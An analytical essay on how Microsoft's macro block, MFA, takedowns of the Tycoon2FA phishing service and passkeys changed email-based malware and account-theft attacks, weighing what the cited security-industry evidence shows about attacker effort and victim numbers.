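A macro attack required the victim to open a document and click one button to enable macros. If the document arrived inside a disk image, the victim also had to open the image first. A OneNote attack required the victim to double-click an embedded file and click past a warning. ClickFix requires even more effort, because the victim has to run a command by hand.

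Each extra step gives the victim another chance to stop. If a share q of victims completes each extra step and there are k extra steps, then

new success rate = old success rate × qᵏ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of messages used to succeed, but victims must now complete two extra steps and half get through each one. The success rate falls to 0.5%, so the attacker has to send four times as many messages to infect the same number of people. The real drop in the success rate is unknown because firms that monitor email can count the messages but often can't see what the recipients did next.

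Other evidence suggests the loss was small. Several antivirus products failed to detect the first malicious OneNote files, and Proofpoint thought those campaigns probably worked well when the messages got through. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) describes ClickFix as a standard method with a high return on investment. An attack that requires the victim to do more can still be profitable if it gets past more of the automatic defences.

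The extra work for attackers is easier to see. Experienced groups had relied on one or a few techniques for long periods, but after the block they had to keep developing new ones. IT Brief UK's *Proofpoint details TA584’s fast-evolving 2025 attacks* (2026) describes a group that tripled its monthly campaigns between March and December 2025 while frequently changing its messages, servers and malware. The work of making these changes evidently did not stop the group from expanding its activity.

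Proofpoint (2023) judged Emotet's operators slow to adapt to the loss of macros, even though they sent more than 25 million messages in 2022, over twice as many as the next group. Groups without the skill to invent a new method can wait for someone else to do it. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes one group adopting a technique and others copying it within weeks or months. Because copying spreads the development work across many attackers, each may have to do much less of it than the pace of change suggests.

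### The mix of attacks and the number of victims

Infections could have fallen, stayed the same or risen as macro campaigns declined. Trend Micro, another security company, reports that its detections of malware in email fell from 2021 to 2022 and credits the macro block. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that total infections fell. But detections exclude the malware that got through, and criminals had just switched to methods that scanners were worse at recognising.

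Malware has since become a small part of malicious email. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) puts traditional malware at 4–6% of malicious payloads from April to June 2026. Almost all the rest tried to steal passwords and other sign-in details. Proofpoint reports 3.7 billion links for stealing sign-in details and 8.3 million for spreading malware, or about 450 to one. Some criminals may have switched from malware to account theft because of the macro block. However, malware's share could also have fallen only because account theft grew, and Microsoft describes the decline as long-term.

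Successful intrusions are a better measure of risk than emails are. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the intrusions Microsoft's response team investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7% the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) adds that the share attributed to social engineering fell from 15% to 7%. If that category excludes phishing, as seems likely from the numbers, the two together rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller change than for phishing alone. Attacks on flaws in public-facing applications rose from 15% to 24%. These are all shares of the cases that one company handled, so even the combined rise doesn't show that more organisations fell victim.

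Financial losses are also hard to connect to the block. Security MEA's *ClickFix Attacks Surge More Than 500%*, which relays figures from the security company ESET, says that ransom payments fell significantly in 2024 while the number of ransomware attacks grew. It suggests this may be due to takedowns of gangs and to exit scams, in which criminals disappear with their partners' money, and perhaps partly to weaker confidence that the gangs would keep their word. Email is only one way to deliver ransomware, so payments could have fallen for these reasons even if macros had not been blocked. None of these sources compares total infections or losses before and after the block, so the case that it lowered either total rests mostly on the burden it placed on attackers.

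### Stolen passwords and stolen sessions

Account theft has better evidence on total risk. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2% overall and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. At that rate, if 1,000 accounts with leaked passwords would be compromised without MFA, about 14 would still be compromised with it. Organisations that use MFA may also take other precautions, which could explain some of the difference, but the reduction would still be large even if the estimate were considerably too high.

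Attackers found ways round the second check. In relay phishing, the victim signs in on a fake page that relays everything between the victim and the real service. The victim completes the second check, and the attacker keeps the session token, the data the service uses to recognise a user who has already signed in. The attacker can then use the token to enter the account without repeating the check. Malware on the victim's computer can steal the token without a fake page.

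Criminals can rent the tools for relay phishing. Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) reported more than a million phishing messages a month from kits that bypass MFA. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft linked an average of 15.1 million messages a month to a single service, Tycoon2FA. The two companies see different email, so these figures can't be compared to measure growth, but relay phishing has clearly become a large business.

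It would be easy to conclude from this growth that MFA has stopped working. Suppose thieves take over 1,000 accounts a year, 990 with a password alone and ten with a stolen session. Every account then adopts MFA, which stops all 990 password thefts, and session theft grows tenfold to 100 accounts. Investigators now find that every stolen account had MFA and that the thieves got round it every time. Yet the total has fallen by 90%. Displacement has cost the defence 90 of the 990 thefts it stopped, so it keeps

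(990 − 90) / 990 ≈ 91%

of its benefit. Session theft would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the gain.

Real attackers have not abandoned passwords to this extent. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying that more than 97% of attacks on identities are still password attacks. This is a share of attacks, not of accounts taken over. Attackers can guess passwords in bulk with little effort, so it makes sense to keep trying as long as some accounts have no second check. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) still claims that MFA can block over 99% of such attacks. Unlike the 2023 estimate, this is a company's general claim, and a defence that blocks 99% of attempts can still miss many of the most skilled ones.

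### Closing the relay route

In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted the servers behind Tycoon2FA, a phishing service. By June the service's volume had fallen by 92%, to 1.2 million messages a month, and no other service had replaced it at a similar scale. One of its main tactics was to hide phishing pages behind a test that checks whether the visitor is human. The number of such pages fell by more than 81% from its March peak. Tycoon2FA had accounted for only 41% of them in March, so other criminals must have used the tactic less as well. If Tycoon2FA's customers had moved to rival services and carried on as before, we would expect those services to have used it more.

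Over the same months, attackers made more fraudulent calls through Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service. By the end of June, the weekly number was nearly ten times its mid-2025 level. Microsoft says calls had risen by about 80% since the start of 2026, so they must already have multiplied more than fivefold before the takedown. Some Tycoon2FA customers may have turned to calls, but the takedown can't have started the trend. The takedown also had little effect on the total number of phishing emails. Microsoft detected 2.4 billion in June, and Tycoon2FA would have made up less than 1% of them even at its earlier volume.

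With phishing-resistant keys, including passkeys, the user's device holds a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the website. The answer is tied to the site's address. A relay page has a different address, so it can't get an answer that works on the real site, even if the user doesn't notice that the page is fake. As with a chip card, there is no reusable code for a thief to collect.

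These keys do not stop malware from stealing a session token after the user has signed in. They also don't stop device code phishing, which Microsoft lists among attackers' newer methods. The victim signs in on the genuine website, but in doing so approves access for the attacker's device. Microsoft (2026) still counts phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards. How well they protect an account depends heavily on whether the old sign-in method remains available. If an account with a passkey also accepts a code sent by text message, an attacker can use a relay page to collect the code.
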